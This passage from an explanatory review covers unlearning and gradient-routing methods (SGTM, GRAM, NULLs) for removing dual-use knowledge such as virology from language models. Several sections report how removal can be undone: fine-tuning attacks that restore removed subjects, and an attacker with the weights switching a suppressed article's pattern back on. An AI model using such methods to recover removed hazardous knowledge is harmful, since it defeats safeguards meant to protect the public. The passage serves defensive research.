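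They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The methods had no information about which weights were reserved. Two, WGA and RMU, appeared in earlier experiments. The third, weight divergence regularisation (WDR), trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Method | How many times less retained performance the least entangled models lost | Consistency |
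|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | Clear gap between models with at most 40% SGTM and those with at least 60% |
| RMU | About 4 | The model with 20% SGTM did as well as the least entangled ones |
| WDR | About 1.3 | Differences within the margin of error |

The result for WGA is the most convincing. It also held for subjects close to biology, which the method did nothing to protect. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms, and the models showed no clear order on the related subjects.

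### Why this is evidence about entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues compared how much other knowledge a model lost for the same rise in its loss on biology. That amount depends on entanglement, the extent to which biology and other subjects share the same structure. Redundancy, by contrast, concerns whether a second copy of the biology knowledge survives.

Redundancy and entanglement can occur separately. The four-weight network had redundancy without entanglement, since it did only one task. If a single weight holds all of a network's knowledge of biology and is also needed to answer a question about history, the two subjects are entangled but the biology has no spare copy. Deleting that weight removes the biology completely and damages the history. Wybitul and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their results concern only entanglement. Their least entangled models could still have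 held as many copies of the biology as the others.

The experiment improves on earlier work by keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same and changing only the model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because altering the training may have changed other properties too. For example, SGTM is designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, so an unlearning method that follows gradients might do less damage because it mainly changes those weights, even though their location isn't specified.

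The models may also have learned different amounts of biology. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model trained entirely with SGTM had learned far less of it than an ordinary model. If that happened here, the same rise in loss might not mean that each model lost the same amount of knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues measured every change from the model's own starting point, which corrects for different starting losses but not for differences in how much biology the models had learned.

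To help separate these explanations, an experimenter could apply SGTM to a random 3.7 per cent of the articles instead of the biology articles, then try to unlearn biology. This would change training in much the same way, but it should not make biology less entangled with other subjects. If unlearning biology still reduced retained performance less than it does in an ordinary model, something other than entanglement must account for at least part of the effect.

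## Removable modules and per-document neurons

SGTM produces a model with or without one subject, but a developer might want to control several subjects separately or remove a single document out of millions. Two designs from 2026 attempt this by setting aside neurons before training. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) give each sensitive subject a removable group of neurons, while natively unlearnable language models (NULLs) give each document its own pattern of neurons.

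### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues developed GRAM at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. They widen the MLP layer in every block with a small module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, and call the rest of the network the core. Training follows two rules:

- On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module both help with the prediction. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from only a random share of it.
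- On other text, the core always learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.

After training, the developer deletes the modules for unwanted subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule that freezes the core during training on any sensitive text, but in the main experiments the core learned from 30 or 50 per cent of that text.

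Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to train a model further. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction, BA, to add to it. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. ROME's edit multiplied one column by one row, whereas in the 800-million-parameter experiment B had about 128 columns and A about 128 rows. The researchers trained a base model without the sensitive text, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. Deleting an adapter restores the base model exactly, so nothing the adapter learned remains.

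### Switching off story topics

They measured performance by the compute ratio, which is one minus the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used. A penalty of 40 per cent is a ratio of 0.6, and a model that does as well as one trained in the ordinary way on all the data has a ratio of 1.

In the smallest test, the researchers trained models with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. To test filtering, the researchers trained five models, each on data that included at most one of those four topics. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The last column of the table shows the ratio after an attacker fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

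| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A filtered model scores 0.78 on topics it never saw, because the other stories teach it most of the language it needs. GRAM matched this score within the margin of error, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal. LoRA scored lower on the removed topics, but this doesn't show that it removed more. All the single-run methods had the same compute budget, so LoRA's base model trained for less time and was worse on the core topics too.

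The freezing rule made a large difference. When the core always learned from the four topics, their ratio after deletion was 0.89, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.97. When the core never learned from them, the ratio after deletion was 0.69, but the score on kept topics fell from 1.04 to 0.88. Letting the core learn from the sensitive text improved the model but made the text's influence harder to remove.

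### Larger models

Next, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the kept and removed subjects. They also resisted relearning much better than MaxEnt when fine-tuned on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

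GRAM combined subjects better than LoRA did. With all four modules switched on, it predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. One GRAM training run can therefore provide 16 combinations of subjects. Adding several LoRA adapters together made predictions worse. In a separate test of 100-million-parameter models, the results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on whether the removable parts were neurons or adapters.

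The researchers then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

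The attack also became relatively weaker as the models grew, because it always used about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of each subject's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the kept subject, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

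Matching a filtered model may not be enough against a determined attacker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a web corpus and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, lowered its PubMed loss to that of an unfiltered model. Some of that improvement may have come from learning how medical papers are written, since both models had trained on web pages. When Glarou and Jaggi regularly interrupted pretraining for a step of gradient ascent on medical text, reaching the unfiltered model's loss took 2.09 million tokens.

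### When half the labels are missing

In the half-labelled test described earlier, GRAM removed more than filtering did, but LoRA did no better than filtering because its base model learned from the unlabelled sensitive text. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text and lets the whole network learn from it, which makes absorption possible.

The researchers tested these models only before any fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the removal would resist an attack. They also had to shrink each module from 10 per cent of the ordinary MLP's width to 1.25 per cent to get good results. The labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology paper. A module could then have few similar labelled examples from which to learn the features needed for absorption.

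The nearest outside test of GRAM's design comes from image generation. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares a removable MLP inspired by GRAM with its own method, which splits each prompt into an unsafe part and a harmless part and sends them through different attention branches. The paper treats 869 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as unsafe. Its method scored 0.95 and the removable MLP scored 0.91 on a measure combining quality on safe classes with suppression of unsafe ones.

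They conclude that the removable MLP isolates unsafe concepts less well than their method, but most of the difference came from the safe classes. With the MLP removed, a classifier recognised the requested unsafe class in 1 per cent of images, compared with 0 per cent for their method and 56 per cent for an ordinary model.

### Sinks for memorised text

NULLs build on an earlier attempt to confine memorised passages. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) began with strict gradient masking, which let only reserved neurons learn from stories that appeared many times in the training data and only general neurons learn from the rest. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, and deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse.

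Ghosal and colleagues give two reasons. The general neurons missed whatever useful patterns the repeated stories contained. They had also come to depend on the reserved neurons, which were active while they trained. The paper calls this co-adaptation. GRAM can have the same problem. When a random module was switched on for every piece of ordinary text, the core's compute ratio without any modules fell to 0.79.

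The solution was to let general neurons learn from every passage and give each passage a fixed subset of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks. This resembles the example-tied dropout that Maini and colleagues used in image classifiers, except that the passages share a pool of neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. In a smaller test, the method still worked when up to 10 per cent of the repetitions had inconsistent labels, but worked much less well at 50 per cent.

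### A pattern for each article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, assigned the sinks to sources of training text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source. Every MLP layer had a backbone of 500 always-active neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. A random number generator seeded with each article's title chose 100 sinks for that article. All the articles shared the attention layers and other weights.

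Nobody labels which facts belong in the sinks. When the model reads a fact that appears in only one article, both the backbone and that article's sinks begin to learn it. Training on every other article then changes the backbone and tends to overwrite the fact there. Each sink is active for only 1 article in 80, so the sinks retain more of the fact. When the model next reads the article, the sinks already predict much of the fact, which leaves little error for the backbone to learn from.

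A simple model shows the effect. Let the strength of the answer be b + s, where b comes from the backbone and s from the article's sinks, and let the target be 1. Suppose each reading adds 40 per cent of the remaining gap to each of b and s, and between readings b falls by 80 per cent and s by 10 per cent. After many readings, b settles at about 0.02 and s at about 0.77, measured just before the next reading, so switching off the sinks at that point removes almost the whole answer.

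If ten articles state the same fact at even intervals, the backbone relearns it ten times as often and settles at about 0.33, while each article's own sinks settle at about 0.52. The model therefore keeps the fact after one article's sinks are removed, partly in the backbone and partly as copies in the other articles' sinks. This redundancy is useful, because a model that had never read that article would still know the fact.

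### Switching an article off or deleting it

Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in each layer. This small overlap lets a pool of 8,000 neurons serve 6 million articles, but each sink belongs to about 75,000 of them.

To make the model forget an article, its operator can stop using that article's pattern. This changes no weights and does not harm other articles, however many the operator switches off. But the knowledge is still there, and it is only suppressed if someone has the weights and the generator, because they can rebuild the pattern from the article's title.

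Ghosal and colleagues suggest making the removal permanent by setting the article's sinks to zero, but their experiments only switch patterns off. Zeroing an article's 100 sinks in a layer would take at least one sink from about 72 per cent of the other articles. One deletion might do little damage, since each of the other articles would lose only 1.25 of its 100 sinks on average, but about 55 deletions would zero half the pool and about 370 would zero 99 per cent of it. GRAM avoids this problem because its subjects don't share modules, though deleting a module leaves in place whatever the core learned about the subject.

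### What the model forgot

Ghosal and colleagues tested the Wikipedia model on fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than it gave several plausible wrong answers on average, after adjusting for length. To simulate forgetting, they replaced an article's pattern with that of the article most similar to it.

Most facts found in only one article disappeared, while facts stated in several articles were largely unaffected. Some single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict many of these, presumably by inferring them from related text. On average, NULLs came close to the retrained model on every kind of fact. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to the finished model, damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target facts.

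The surviving facts could have come from the similar article's sinks rather than the backbone, because that article's pattern was active. Running the model without any sinks would show how much the backbone stores, although the model never trained in that state and might do badly for other reasons.

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues grouped web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the Harry Potter pattern switched off, the model predicted text from the books about as well as a model trained only on the web pages. They then fine-tuned both models on part of the books and tested them on the rest. Both improved at about the same rate, whereas fine-tuning an ordinary model reversed the unlearning done by NPO within ten steps.

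Because the comparison is with a model that never saw the books, this is good evidence that little specific to them remained in the parts of the network still in use. But the Harry Potter pattern stayed off during fine-tuning, and an attacker with the full weights could switch it on instead of training the model.

When Ghosal and colleagues raised the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 and enlarged the pool in proportion, the model remembered the articles better. The right answers went from about as likely as the wrong ones to 5.8 times as likely, while the knowledge left after switching the pattern off showed no consistent change. In Maini and colleagues' image classifiers, however, adding always-active neurons made removal less complete, so the location of extra capacity seems to matter more than the amount.

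NULLs also matched an ordinary model on four general tests, averaging 56.0 per cent against 55.5. These tests may reveal little damage, because they may be too hard for models this small. On one two-choice test, for example, the scores were 53 and 51 per cent, barely better than guessing.

### Choosing in advance

Both designs require a developer to decide before training what might need to be removed. GRAM has no module for a subject that becomes a concern only after training. In NULLs, one switch controls a whole article, but a person who asks to be removed may appear in thousands of articles that also cover other people. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a predefined source. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, accept a similar limit for a model that recognises people across cameras, where switching off the removable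 branch can't erase someone whose pictures trained the core.

The choice of source also determines what counts as forgetting. When each source is an article, NULLs perform what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. This suits a copyright claim on one article, but it does not help a developer who wants to remove a dangerous method described in twenty articles. Grouping articles by subject would make NULLs more like GRAM, but developers would lose separate control over each article.

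A deployed NULLs model must also choose a pattern for every prompt. The proposed system picks the source whose text is most similar to the prompt. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet extended it to questions that draw on several sources.

Neither design has been tested at the scale of the leading commercial models. The largest model tested with NULLs had 1 billion parameters and the largest with GRAM had 5 billion. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used removable neurons in later training, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

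Roland and colleagues also warn that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. Much of the knowledge a model needs to explain how a vaccine works could also help someone modify a virus. If that shared knowledge is stored in the core, deleting the virology module leaves it in place. If it is stored in the module, deleting the module damages the model's knowledge of vaccines. Filtering has the same problem, because someone has to decide which documents to leave out.
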